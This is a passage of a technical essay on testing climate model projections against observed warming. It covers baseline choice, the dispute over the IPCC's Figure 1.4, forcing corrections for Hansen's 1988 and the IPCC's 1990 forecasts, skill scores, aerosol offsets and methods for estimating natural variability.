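Converting temperatures to anomalies, by subtracting the average over a baseline period, removes a constant offset. If a model is always 1 °C too cold, its baseline average is also 1 °C too cold, so the subtraction cancels the error without changing the trend. The offset could still matter if a simulated planet that starts too cold also responds differently to forcing.

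A simple energy balance model suggests that this effect is small. In the one used by Hawkins and Sutton, the warming for each extra watt per square metre, before any feedbacks, is

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta S} = \frac{T}{4S}$$

where $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvin and $S$ is the absorbed sunlight, about 238 watts per square metre. At 287 K this gives about 0.30 °C. Starting one degree warmer or colder changes $T$ by only a third of a percent, and even with the accompanying changes in reflectivity the result stays between 0.298 and 0.305.

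The full models include feedbacks that this formula omits, but their results support the same conclusion. Across 42 CMIP5 models, Hawkins and Sutton found no significant correlation between a model's average temperature and the warming it projects for this century. They warn that the argument is weaker if feedbacks change strongly with temperature. The argument also does not apply to regional questions such as sea ice loss, where it matters whether the model is above or below freezing. For the global trend, anomalies are the right choice, although one Bayesian study discussed later used absolute temperatures.

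### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has no effect on a trend, but it can strongly affect how far apart two lines appear on a graph. If the model warms steadily at a rate $b_m$ and the record at $b_o$, the gap between them in year $t$ is

$$G(t) = (b_m - b_o)(t - t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is the middle of the baseline period. Suppose the model warms at 0.26 °C per decade and the record at 0.20. With a baseline of 1961–1990, the lines cross in the middle of 1975, and by 2025 the gap has grown for about five decades to 0.30 °C. With 1981–2010, they cross twenty years later and the gap in 2025 is only 0.18 °C. The model is exactly as wrong in both graphs.

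Observed temperatures also vary around the trend, so a short baseline adds an error. Aligning a smooth projection with a single year that was 0.1 °C above the trend makes the whole projection 0.1 °C too high.

Hawkins and Sutton tested how much the choice of baseline affects evaluations of the models. They counted the years from 1861 to 2005 in which HadCRUT4 fell outside given percentiles of the CMIP5 runs. In a reliable ensemble, the observations would be above the 95th percentile in about 5% of years, or about 7 of the 145.

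| Baseline | Years above 95th percentile | Years above 75th | Years below 25th | Years below 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 7 | 36 | 36 | 7 |
| 1861–2005 | 3 | 35 | 37 | 4 |
| 1861–1890 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| 1911–1930 | 13 | 68 | 10 | 0 |
| 1961–1990 | 1 | 27 | 31 | 2 |

The ensemble looks close to reliable when the baseline is the whole period, but much too cold when the baseline is 1911–1930. This is probably because the observed record was cool relative to the models in those years, so aligning the two there raises the observations in all other years relative to the models. A suspected cold bias in early ocean measurements may explain part of that coolness.

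A long baseline averages out natural swings, but a recent one has better observations and better-known forcing. Hawkins and Sutton conclude that no choice is perfect and recommend repeating the analysis with several baselines, or comparing trends instead. For a test of warming since 1970, 1981–2010 is a reasonable main choice, with 1961–1990 as a check. A single year is never a suitable baseline because it doesn't average out natural swings.

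### The dispute over Figure 1.4

The best-known argument about baselines concerned Figure 1.4 of the IPCC's 2013 report, which compared observed temperatures with the ranges projected in the panel's four earlier reports, from 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007. The second draft, which leaked in late 2012, aligned all the series on the observed value for 1990. Recent observations then lay at or below the lower edge of most of the ranges, even though the text placed them near the middle. The IPCC's *Expert and Government Review Comments* show that several reviewers noticed the contradiction. Canada's government warned that it could make the IPCC seem biased.

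The final version of the IPCC report's *Introduction* aligned the first three projections with smoothed observations at 1990. It replaced the shaded range for the 2007 report with individual model runs and dropped Figure 1.5, which had shown the 2007 projections on their own. The observations now fell mostly inside the projections.

Steve McIntyre accused the IPCC of hiding a failure. In *IPCC: Fixing the Facts* (2013), a post on his blog Climate Audit, he argued that the IPCC had moved the old projections down without justification and had not shown the new graph to outside reviewers. The climate scientist Curry (2013) drew attention to his criticism. In a comment that Skeptical Science later quoted, the economist Ross McKitrick added that the starting value does not affect the difference in trends, which he considered the main issue.

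Defenders replied that the draft had been wrong. In *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think*, dana1981 (2013) explained that 1990 was an unusually hot year, while the projections were averages without such fluctuations, so aligning the two at 1990 made every projection too warm. The US government had made the same point in its review and asked for a 1961–1990 baseline. The IPCC had set a precedent in its 2007 report by starting the older projections from a decadal average.

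The defenders were right about the alignment. McKitrick was also right that realigning the lines cannot remove a difference in trend, so the warming should be compared directly. The IPCC lists the projected warming from 1990 to 2010 as 0.28 to 0.72 °C in its first report, 0.19 to 0.38 °C in its second and 0.17 to 0.52 °C in its third. Observed warming was about 0.15 °C per decade, or 0.30 °C over the period, which is inside all three ranges but only just inside the first. This is weak evidence for the projections because each range combines different emission scenarios, and the bottom of the first range comes from its lowest scenario.

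McIntyre had a stronger case on the 2007 projections. In Climate Audit's *Fixing the Facts 2* (2013), he pointed out that the draft had taken the range of those projections from a published graph with a clear baseline and placed it correctly. Recent observations were below that range. By his estimate, the uncertainty range in the final figure was about twice as wide. Richard Betts of the Met Office accepted that the draft had placed the range correctly but called the new comparison scientifically better.

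There was good reason to prefer the individual runs to the original range, which came from a simple model tuned to imitate 19 full models and showed one standard deviation either side of their mean. That range included no El Niños, and roughly a third of the full models would normally lie outside a band of that width, so a few observed years below it are weak evidence that the models failed. One reviewer, the climate scientist Reto Knutti, had asked why the draft relied on a simple model when runs from the full models were available.

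The new graph still made the 2007 projections harder to check, because it showed overlapping runs with no shaded range. The text did say that the observed trend over the last decade was smaller than the average of those projections.

McIntyre also wrote that no outside reviewer had suggested removing Figure 1.5, but the IPCC's published comments show that the US government recommended deleting both graphs. His objection that the replacement did not go back to outside reviewers was better founded.

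### Counting runs and joining them

Some modelling centres submit one run and others submit ten or more. If every run counts equally, the centre with the most computer time has the most influence on the average. Suppose one model has ten runs that warm at 0.30 °C per decade, and nine other models have one run each at 0.20. The average over runs is 0.25 °C per decade, but the average over models is 0.21. To give each model the same weight, the calculation averages its runs first:

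$$\bar{T} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{r=1}^{n_m} T_{m,r}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $n_m$ is the number of runs from model $m$.

This formula suits the ensemble mean but not the range, because averaging a model's runs removes some of their natural variability. The range can be calculated from a single run per model, or from all the runs, with each given a weight of $1/n_m$ when calculating percentiles. The second method uses more of the data and avoids an arbitrary choice of run.

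Published comparisons differ in how they treat models with several runs. The IPCC's 2013 report used one run per model in one graph, according to a caption that HotWhopper (2013) quotes, but took the extremes from all runs in another, according to a caption reproduced by GreenFacts. *Does the observational evidence in AR5 support its/the CMIP5 models' TCR ranges?* (Lewis, 2013) reproduces a graph by McIntyre that avoids this choice by showing a separate spread of trends for each model with several runs and grouping the models with only one.

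Some climate models are closely related, even when a test gives each one equal weight. The list used by Hawkins and Sutton includes four versions of the model from NASA's Goddard Institute, which share much of their code. Treating them as four independent models will overstate the amount of evidence.

Each historical run should also be joined to the scenario run that continues from its final state, at the end of 2005 for CMIP5 and the end of 2014 for CMIP6. Joining it to a different run can create a false jump, because the two may be in different phases of El Niño. Anomalies should be calculated after the join, so that both parts share one baseline.

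Researchers also have to choose a scenario. Cowtan and colleagues used the high-emission RCP8.5, while Hawkins and Sutton used the more moderate RCP4.5. Richardson and colleagues found that the choice made little difference over the four scenario years they needed, 2006 to 2009. A comparison that runs to 2025 includes 20 years of scenario forcing for CMIP5 and 11 for CMIP6, long enough for errors in the assumed forcing to matter.

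## Separating errors in assumed emissions from errors in the model

A projection starts from assumed emissions, converts them into concentrations of gases and particles, converts those into forcing, and then calculates the warming. An error at any step changes the result. If governments ban a gas that the scenario expected to increase, even a perfect model will project too much warming. Nobody expects climate modellers to foresee treaties or recessions, so a test of the model has to remove the error caused by the assumed emissions.

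Errors in forcing can come from the science as well as from the emissions scenario. In its 1995 report, the IPCC projected 405 parts per million of carbon dioxide for 2016, close to the measured value of 404. However, Hausfather points out that the report used a forcing of 4.37 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, whereas later reports use 3.7. A method that corrects for all differences in forcing removes both kinds of error, so it tests only the last step, from forcing to temperature.

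### Dividing the warming by the forcing

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) calculates an "implied TCR" for each projection and for the real world by multiplying the slope of a regression of temperature on human forcing by 3.7 watts per square metre. This is the formula for estimating TCR from past warming, except that it counts only human forcing. Suppose a model warms by 0.30 °C per decade while its forcing grows by 0.60 watts per square metre per decade. Its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.30 / 0.60 = 1.85 °C. If the real world warms by 0.20 °C per decade while its forcing grows by 0.40 watts per square metre per decade, its implied TCR is also 1.85 °C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the model responded correctly to the forcing it received.

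The heat budget $N = F - \lambda T$ explains why this works. While forcing rises steadily, the ocean takes up heat roughly in proportion to the surface warming, so $N \approx \kappa T$, where $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the ocean absorbs heat. Then

$$T = \frac{F}{\lambda + \kappa}$$

and the ratio of warming to forcing depends only on the model's feedbacks and its ocean, not on how fast emissions grew.

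The implied transient climate response (TCR) is unreliable when the forcing changes abruptly. If the forcing accelerates, the surface temperature lags behind and the implied TCR is too low. If the forcing stops rising, the surface keeps warming for decades and the implied TCR is too high. Volcanic eruptions change the forcing within months, so Hausfather and colleagues leave volcanic and solar changes out of the denominator, although the observed temperatures still include their effects.

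The real forcing is also uncertain. Hausfather and colleagues combined 1,000 estimates of it with five temperature records to get 5,000 versions of the observed ratio. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Gavin Schmidt says that most of this uncertainty comes from aerosols. He also says the correction is not obvious, because the same forcing may warm the surface more when it comes from one gas than from another. A 2007 RealClimate post used a weight of 1.32 for CFCs and 1.1 for methane. Hausfather and colleagues used unweighted forcings because some of the early papers provide only those.

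### Seventeen projections since 1970

The team searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports and compared each of the 17 with observations from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

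On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B from 1988, and three projected too little. On implied TCR, 14 were consistent. Mitchell's 1970 projection and Hansen's Scenario C had implied TCRs that were too high, and Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection had one that was too low. Schmidt attributes the 1971 error to missing physics, an omission Schneider corrected a few years later.

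The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections probably overstates the improvement. Two of the projections that became consistent, from 1977 and 1981, already had forcings within the observational range. The adjustment also adds the uncertainty about real forcing, which widens the confidence interval and makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. The 17 results are also not independent, because five come from two papers by Hansen's group, and several of the 1970s projections relied on the same estimate of climate sensitivity.

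A bias in the other direction makes the model trends about 7% too high, because Hausfather and colleagues had no ocean temperatures from the old models to blend with air temperatures.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, used a model whose ocean currents carried a fixed amount of heat, so it could not produce El Niños. They ran each scenario only once. The random variation in a single year of such a run has a standard deviation of about 0.1 °C, according to RealClimate's 2007 post, so trends are a better test than individual years.

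Forcing grows exponentially in Scenario A and roughly linearly in Scenario B, and stays almost constant after 2000 in Scenario C. Hansen's team called B "perhaps the most plausible". RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) reports that in 1998 the climatologist Pat Michaels told Congress the predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph that showed only Scenario A.

The main error in Hansen's assumed emissions was in gases other than carbon dioxide, which increased much less than he had assumed. For carbon dioxide, *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (McKitrick and Christy, 2018) calculates that Scenario A implied 410 parts per million in 2017 and Scenario B 403, compared with a measured 407. RealClimate's 2018 post finds that excess CFCs account for almost all of Scenario B's excess forcing. The scenario also had too much methane and nitrous oxide, but that roughly made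 up for human influences it left out. Such a breakdown was difficult to check for years because the published graphs showed only total forcing, as Steve McIntyre complained in Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008).

Estimates of the excess forcing differ, and the choice of estimate affects how accurate the model appears. The last column below shows Scenario B's warming rate for 1984 to 2025, 0.29 °C per decade, divided by each estimate, for comparison with the observed 0.23 °C per decade.

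| Source | Period | Excess forcing growth in Scenario B | Corrected trend, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClimate (2007) | 1984–2003 | 5–10% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Skeptical Science's *Hansen 1988 Update* | 1988–2010 | 19% (real forcing 16% lower) | 0.24 |
| RealClimate (2018) | 1984–2012 | 20–30% | 0.22–0.24 |
| Hausfather and colleagues | 1988–2017 | 27% | 0.23 |

The model matches the record almost exactly with the larger corrections, but still warms about 20% too fast with the smallest. None of these estimates extends to 2025, so the figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the excess has stayed the same.

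The result also depends on the end date. In 2017 the GISTEMP trend since 1984 was only 0.19 °C per decade, and Scenario B matched observations much less well. Hausfather and colleagues found that from 1988 to 2017 Scenario B warmed 54% too much, while its forcing grew 27% too fast. Its ratio of warming to forcing was about 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21 times the observed ratio. Allowing for the 7% bias from air temperatures reduces the excess from 21% to about 13%. The forcing error explains a little over half of the original mismatch, and a model that was somewhat too sensitive could explain the rest. RealClimate's 2018 post suggests that an ECS of about 3.6 °C would have matched better than the model's 4.2 °C.

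The three scenarios also provide a check on the method, because they come from one model and should therefore give the same implied TCR. From 1988 to 2017, Scenario A warmed by about 0.30 °C per decade with forcing that grew 97% too fast. Dividing by 1.97 gives 0.15 °C per decade, which is below the observed trend of about 0.18. The same calculation for Scenario B gives 0.22. The correction therefore makes the same model look too insensitive in Scenario A and too sensitive in Scenario B. Some of this difference is chance, since each scenario is a single run, but it also fits the expected lag in warming when forcing accelerates. An error of about 20% in either direction seems realistic for projections with such different forcing.

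McKitrick and Christy argue that the forcing needs no correction. They calculate trends of 0.34, 0.29 and 0.18 °C per decade for Scenarios A, B and C from 1982 to 2017, compared with 0.19 in GISTEMP. The closest match is Scenario C, in which greenhouse gases stop increasing in 2000. They suggest this may be because the gases have had very little effect since the 1990s. They also object that converting concentrations into forcing is part of the model, so critics may count errors in that step against the model.

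McKitrick and Christy are right about the conversion, but most of the excess in Scenario B came from the assumed concentrations. They originally wrote in their post that Scenario B contained no gases except carbon dioxide. Nick Stokes, a commenter who had analysed the scenario files, pointed out that this was wrong and that real forcing had been between the levels in Scenarios B and C. McKitrick and Christy corrected the statement but kept their conclusion. Later data count against that conclusion, because Scenario C's trend to 2025 is only about two-thirds of the observed trend.

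### The IPCC's 1990 forecast

The *Policymakers Summary* of the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, predicted warming of about 0.3 °C per decade during the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5, if governments did little to limit emissions. It predicted about 1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2025. The GISTEMP trend since 1984, 0.23 °C per decade, amounts to about 0.8 °C over those 35 years.

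The scenario was the main reason for the difference. It assumed 418 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2016, 14 more than measured, and much faster growth in halocarbons than occurred. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, puts the projected increase in forcing from 1990 to 2017 at 1.6 watts per square metre and the best estimate of the real increase at 1.1. These are about 0.59 and 0.41 per decade, almost the same rates as in the worked example above. The chapter concludes that the 1990 projection agrees with observations once the forcing is corrected.

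In an earlier check of the 1990 report's forecast, the climate scientists David Frame and Dáithí Stone did not correct the forcing. The report's best estimate was 1.1 °C of warming by 2030, and The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true* explains that they took half of this, 0.55 °C, as the expected value for 2010. LiveScience (2012) gives the observed warming as 0.35 or 0.39 °C, depending on the record. Frame and Stone still found the forecast consistent with observations after allowing for natural variability. Because the forecast passed even though observed warming was about a third lower than expected, the result mostly shows that a 20-year test can rule out little.

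The 1990 report also included a scenario with moderate emission controls, under which the projected warming was about 0.2 °C per decade, closer to the observed trend. However, a test of the model should use the scenario whose forcing came closest to reality. If the scenario is chosen because its temperature fits, an error in the model can cancel an error in the scenario.

The IPCC has "medium confidence" that the early projections, taken together, are consistent with later observations, especially after correcting for forcing. It describes the evidence as limited but in high agreement.

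### McKitrick's and Lewis's objections

In a post on Judith Curry's blog, McKitrick challenged the paper by Hausfather and colleagues on several grounds. One was that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled the early part of the record and El Niños had also affected the trend. When he statistically removed both effects, the observed trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Hansen's Scenario B and the IPCC's 1990 forecast both showed significantly more warming than these adjusted observations.

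Removing such events is reasonable, but this comparison has two problems. Scenario B includes an invented eruption in 1995, and another in 2015 by McKitrick and Christy's account, so removing the real eruption from the observations alone treats the two differently. McKitrick also describes a regression on volcanic forcing and El Niño with no term for human forcing. Volcanic cooling was concentrated early in the period, so such a regression can attribute some of the human-caused warming to recovery from Pinatubo and remove too much of the trend. By McKitrick's test, the raw and adjusted trends do not differ significantly. The comparison also does not correct for the excess forcing in the scenarios.

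McKitrick also objects to the regression of temperature on forcing. Human forcing behaves like a nonstationary series, which has no fixed level or trend line to return to. Regressions on such series can show strong relationships that arose by chance and error ranges that are too narrow. His tests suggest that temperature does return to a trend line, so he argues that it cannot be a simple linear function of forcing. When he regressed year-to-year changes instead, the confidence intervals for the observed TCR included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones.

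McKitrick's warning about precision is fair, especially for the shortest records, but he concedes that using year-to-year changes "wipes out a lot of information". Human forcing grows by only about 0.04 watts per square metre a year, which produces around 0.02 °C of warming, while El Niño can shift the temperature by 0.1 °C or more. A regression on annual changes will therefore show almost no relationship, even if the long-term relationship is strong. A long-term relationship is also expected on physical grounds, because the heat budget links temperature to the level of forcing. Dividing total warming by total forcing avoids the regression, though the uncertainty in that ratio is still large.

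Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, noted in a comment published with McKitrick's post that the models of the early 1970s included only carbon dioxide. By the IPCC's 2013 estimates, total forcing has grown over 50% faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that matches the observed warming with carbon dioxide alone must therefore respond over 50% too strongly to forcing.

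Hausfather and colleagues found the same tendency. Five of the 1970s models they assessed have implied TCRs at the high end of the observational range, probably because the models left out the delay caused by ocean heat uptake. Mitchell's projection matched the observed warming very well only because its excessive response offset its missing forcing. Lewis's criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat the accuracy of the early temperature forecasts as evidence that their physics was right. It applies less to the implied TCR results, which divide each model's warming by its own forcing. The problem is also smaller if aerosol cooling has largely cancelled the warming from the other gases, as Hausfather judged.

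McKitrick also points out that the emission scenarios behind most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. That doesn't count against the climate models, but it matters to anyone who used the projections to plan.

### Skill against a forecast of no change

A consistency test gives only a pass or a fail. A skill score measures how much better a projection did than a simple alternative. For a trend it can be written as

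$$S = 1 - \frac{|b_m - b_o|}{|b_{ref} - b_o|}$$

where $b_m$ is the projected trend, $b_o$ the observed trend and $b_{ref}$ the trend in the reference forecast. A perfect projection scores 1. A score below zero means that the reference did better. With no change as the reference, $b_{ref}$ is zero, and a projection that warms 54% too fast scores 0.46. Hausfather and colleagues give a median of 0.48 for Scenario B, whose overestimate was about that size.

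| Projection | Period | Skill, temperature alone | Skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
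| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The average score over all the projections is 0.69 on both measures, so correcting the forcing did not make the models look more accurate overall. It raised the scores of projections with too much forcing and lowered those of projections that had been right partly by luck. Many of the scores are also very uncertain. For example, the uncertainty range for the 2001 report's score on implied TCR is −0.13 to 0.98.

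Green, Armstrong and Soon reached a very different conclusion in 2009 when they compared the IPCC's warming rate of 0.03 °C a year with a forecast of no change. The two forecasts had practically the same errors for 1992 to 2008. When they applied the IPCC's rate to 1851 to 1975, its errors were over seven times larger than those of the no-change forecast.

The long test provides little evidence about climate models because the IPCC's rate depended on forcing that grew by about 0.59 watts per square metre per decade, far faster than in the nineteenth century. No climate model would have projected 0.3 °C per decade for the 1850s. The short test was fair, but it lasted only 16 years, and a forecast of no change is less accurate now that the warming has continued. RealClimate's 2018 post found that all three of Hansen's scenarios were more accurate than a forecast that temperature would stay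 at its 1964–1983 average.

When a forecast is about as accurate as a prediction of no change, the choice of temperature record can still determine which one does better. Friedman, in *Have Past IPCC Temperature Projections/Predictions Been Accurate?*, uses an observed trend of 0.14 °C per decade for 1990 to 2018. The IPCC's 1990 forecast of 0.3 is then off by 0.16, while a prediction of no change is off by 0.14, so the IPCC forecast has slightly negative skill. If the observed trend is 0.20, as in Cowtan and Way's record for 1988 to 2017, its skill is 0.5. Friedman finds that the forecasts in the next three IPCC reports did much better than a prediction of no change.

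He also proposes a harder test, comparing the IPCC's 1990 forecast with a line that extends the 1910–1990 trend of 0.11 °C per decade. The line is much closer than the forecast if the observed trend is 0.14 °C per decade, and slightly closer if it is 0.20. If the observed trend is 0.23, the line misses by 0.12 and the forecast by only 0.07. A straight line is a better reference than no change for this purpose, because the world was already warming in 1990 and the models differed in projecting that it would warm faster.

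### Updating the forcing in newer models

A full climate model is too expensive to run again whenever a forcing estimate changes. Researchers can instead use a simple model to estimate the effect of the change and add it to the original result:

$$T_{adj} = T_{run} + [T_{simple}(F_{new}) - T_{simple}(F_{old})]$$

Two papers from 2014 applied this idea to CMIP5. In *Reconciling warming trends*, Schmidt, Shindell and Tsigaridis estimated how the ensemble would have warmed with updated forcings. Huber and Knutti used a simpler climate model to calculate the effect of weaker sunlight and more volcanic particles than the scenarios had assumed. Both found that the updates removed part of the excess warming, including some from 1998 to 2012, when observed warming was slow.

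The forcing correction is modest over longer periods. RealClimate estimates that it lowers the CMIP5 average by about 0.1 °C in 2022, twice the effect of blending air and water temperatures. With a TCR of 1.8 °C, that implies a forcing error of roughly 0.2 watts per square metre. In Hausfather's 2017 comparison, CMIP5 air temperatures had warmed 16% faster than observations since 1970, and blending reduced the excess to 9%. He cites later research that attributes the rest to natural variability, small volcanic eruptions and a dimmer sun.

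Such updates can bias the test. Because the models projected more warming than was observed, scientists looked hard for missing cooling influences and may not have searched as hard for missing warming ones. Satellites measure sunlight and volcanic particles fairly well, so those corrections are more reliable than changes to industrial aerosols. The safest approach is to update every forcing for which better data exist, regardless of how the update changes the result.

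Testing CMIP6 projections under SSP2-4.5 requires checking whether the scenario has matched real forcing since 2014. Carbon dioxide has stayed close to the scenario, and moderate differences in emissions would not change its concentration much in a decade. The main doubt is about aerosols, because China cut its sulphur pollution faster than the scenario assumed, and the limits on sulphur in shipping fuel from 2020 may have added to the difference. The scenario also could not include the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga or the actual strength of the current solar cycle.

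If real aerosol cooling weakened faster than in the scenario, the models received too little forcing. They should warm too slowly after 2014, so this error cannot explain why a model warms too fast. With a TCR of 1.8 °C, a forcing shortfall that grows to 0.1 watts per square metre would lower a model's temperature by about 0.05 °C. That hardly affects a trend since 1970, but it would lower the trend over the decade from 2015 by nearly a fifth of the current rate of human-caused warming. CMIP7 historical runs should reduce the problem because they use observed forcings until the end of 2021.

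### How aerosols can hide a model that is too sensitive

Aerosols make it harder to judge a model by its hindcast. They reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which offsets part of the greenhouse forcing, but how much is uncertain. A model with too much aerosol cooling can still reproduce the observed warming if its climate sensitivity is too high, because the two errors cancel.

Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3.5 watts per square metre since pre-industrial times and the world has warmed by 1.2 °C. The table shows three models that all reproduce this warming. It also shows each model's warming over a period when greenhouse forcing rose by 1.8 watts per square metre while aerosols stayed constant, and its eventual warming above pre-industrial levels if greenhouse forcing reached 5.0 and the aerosols disappeared.

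| Aerosol forcing, W/m² | Net forcing, W/m² | TCR needed | Warming with steady aerosols | Warming without aerosols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 °C | 0.7 °C | 2.0 °C |
| −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 °C | 0.9 °C | 2.4 °C |
| −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 °C | 1.1 °C | 3.0 °C |

Total warming since the nineteenth century cannot distinguish these models, even though their projections differ by 1 °C. The real world's implied TCR has the same weakness, because its denominator includes the uncertain aerosol forcing.

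The warming trend since 1980 is a better test of a model's climate sensitivity than the total warming since 1850, provided that the shorter period is long enough for natural variability to average out. Aerosol cooling grew quickly in the decades after the Second World War but has changed much less since about 1980, because falling pollution in Europe and North America offset the growth in Asia. A model with too much aerosol cooling and too high a sensitivity will therefore tend to warm too little before 1980 and too much afterwards.

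## Estimating how far natural variability can shift a trend

Whether a period is long enough for natural variability to average out depends on how large the natural swings are and how long they last. A climate model should reproduce the size of those swings about right, but not their timing. Each historical run starts in 1850 from an arbitrary moment in a longer simulation. The atmosphere and ocean are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs of the same model produce El Niños in different years. As Santer (2017) points out, models and observations will therefore always show different warming rates over a decade, so a test needs an estimate of how large that difference could be.

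### How trend uncertainty shrinks with length

Suppose yearly temperatures scatter independently around a straight line with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of a trend fitted to $n$ years is

$$s_b = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

Doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error of the trend by a factor of about 2.8, because a longer record has more data and spans more time. The table shows the standard error when $\sigma$ is 0.1 °C. In the last column, neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5.

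| Length of record | Independent years, °C per decade | Correlated years, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50 years | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the forced trend is 0.20 °C per decade, then with independent noise alone, 95% of 15-year trends would fall between about 0.08 and 0.32 °C per decade. Over 50 years, the range is only 0.18 to 0.22. Comparing the observed trend with a single model run is less certain because the run has its own noise. The difference between the observed and modeled 15-year trends has a standard error of about 0.085 °C per decade.

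Real temperatures are correlated because an El Niño or La Niña lasts for many months. The usual correction replaces the number of data points with a smaller effective number:

$$n_e = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between each month's departure from the trend line and the next month's. With $r = 0.8$, 180 months (15 years) count as only 180 × 0.2 / 1.8 = 20 independent months, and the standard error is about three times as large. If monthly temperatures scatter by 0.1 °C, correcting for the correlation raises the standard error of the trend from 0.017 to about 0.05 °C per decade.

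This formula assumes that the correlation fades by the same factor $r$ every month. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) consider that assumption inadequate for global temperature and use a noise model called ARMA(1,1). In this model, the correlation is $r$ after one month and then fades by a different factor $\phi$ each month. Each independent value then takes $1 + 2r/(1-\phi)$ months. With $r = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.9$ that is 17 months, so the 180 months count as about 11 independent values rather than 20.

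Neither formula can allow for a swing longer than the record used to estimate $r$. For example, a natural oscillation with a period of 60 years that moved global temperature by 0.1 °C either side of its average would add about 0.08 °C per decade to a 30-year trend during its rising phase. That is four times the standard error for independent years. Researchers need much longer simulations or records to find out whether such slow swings exist.

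### Three ways to measure variability

In a control run, modellers keep the forcing at its pre-industrial level for centuries, so once the model has settled, any trend is internal variability. A 1,000-year control run contains 20 separate 50-year periods, and the standard deviation of their trends measures how far variability alone can shift a 50-year trend. The method assumes that variability was the same in the pre-industrial climate as it is today, which may be wrong. *Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gastineau, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that warming could strengthen El Niño and weaken slow temperature swings in the Atlantic.

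A large ensemble from one model has the advantage that its runs cover the same years as the test and include the changing forcing. The spread of their trends measures natural variability. Averaging the runs removes most of this variability, but not all of it. If the trends of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.06 °C per decade, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.01 °C per decade. The main weakness is that the spread comes from one model, whose El Niños may be too strong or too weak, so it is safer to calculate the spread separately for several models.

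Researchers can also subtract an estimate of the forced response from the observed record and treat the remainder as variability. This uses the real climate's variability, but the remainder also includes measurement errors and any error in the estimated forced response. The record is short, with time for only about three cycles of a 60-year oscillation since 1850.

Simpson and colleagues suggest using the observed variability to check the models. Statisticians can generate many artificial histories with the same statistical properties as the observed variability, then compare the spread of trends in those histories with the spread in a large ensemble.

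### Removing El Niño, volcanoes and the sun by regression

Instead of allowing for natural variability, researchers can try to remove it from the record. Foster and Rahmstorf do this by fitting

$$T(t) = g(t) + c_1 E(t-k_1) + c_2 A(t-k_2) + c_3 S(t-k_3) + u(t)$$

where $E$ is an index of El Niño, $A$ the amount of volcanic aerosol, $S$ the number of sunspots and $u$ the remaining noise. The delays $k$ allow temperature to respond some months later. The function $g$ is a smooth curve for the long-term warming.

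The method first smooths the record over about 20 years, then fits the three indices to what is left and subtracts their estimated effects from the record. It smooths the adjusted record again and repeats the process four times, by which point the adjustments change by less than 0.01 °C. Because $g$ can bend, the method avoids the weakness of McKitrick's regression, which had no term for human forcing.

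Removing natural variability from the data can change the result of a test. Foster and Rahmstorf found no acceleration in warming since 1970 at the 95% confidence level in the raw data, but they found an acceleration at over 98% confidence in the adjusted versions of all five records they used.

Such confidence levels are probably too high. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) considers the adjustment credible but notes that the adjusted data still contain some natural variability and that the statistical tests ignore the adjustment's uncertainty. Foster and Rahmstorf also say they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

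The regression also assumes that a given change in the El Niño index always has the same effect on global temperature. But Xie and Kosaka (2017) report in *What Caused the Global Surface Warming Hiatus of 1998–2013* that the tropical Pacific seems to affect global temperature more strongly from decade to decade than from year to year. Foster and Rahmstorf estimate the effect from variations around a 20-year smooth, so their method probably removes too little of the slow Pacific variability and leaves the rest in $g$.

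### Giving a model the observed Pacific

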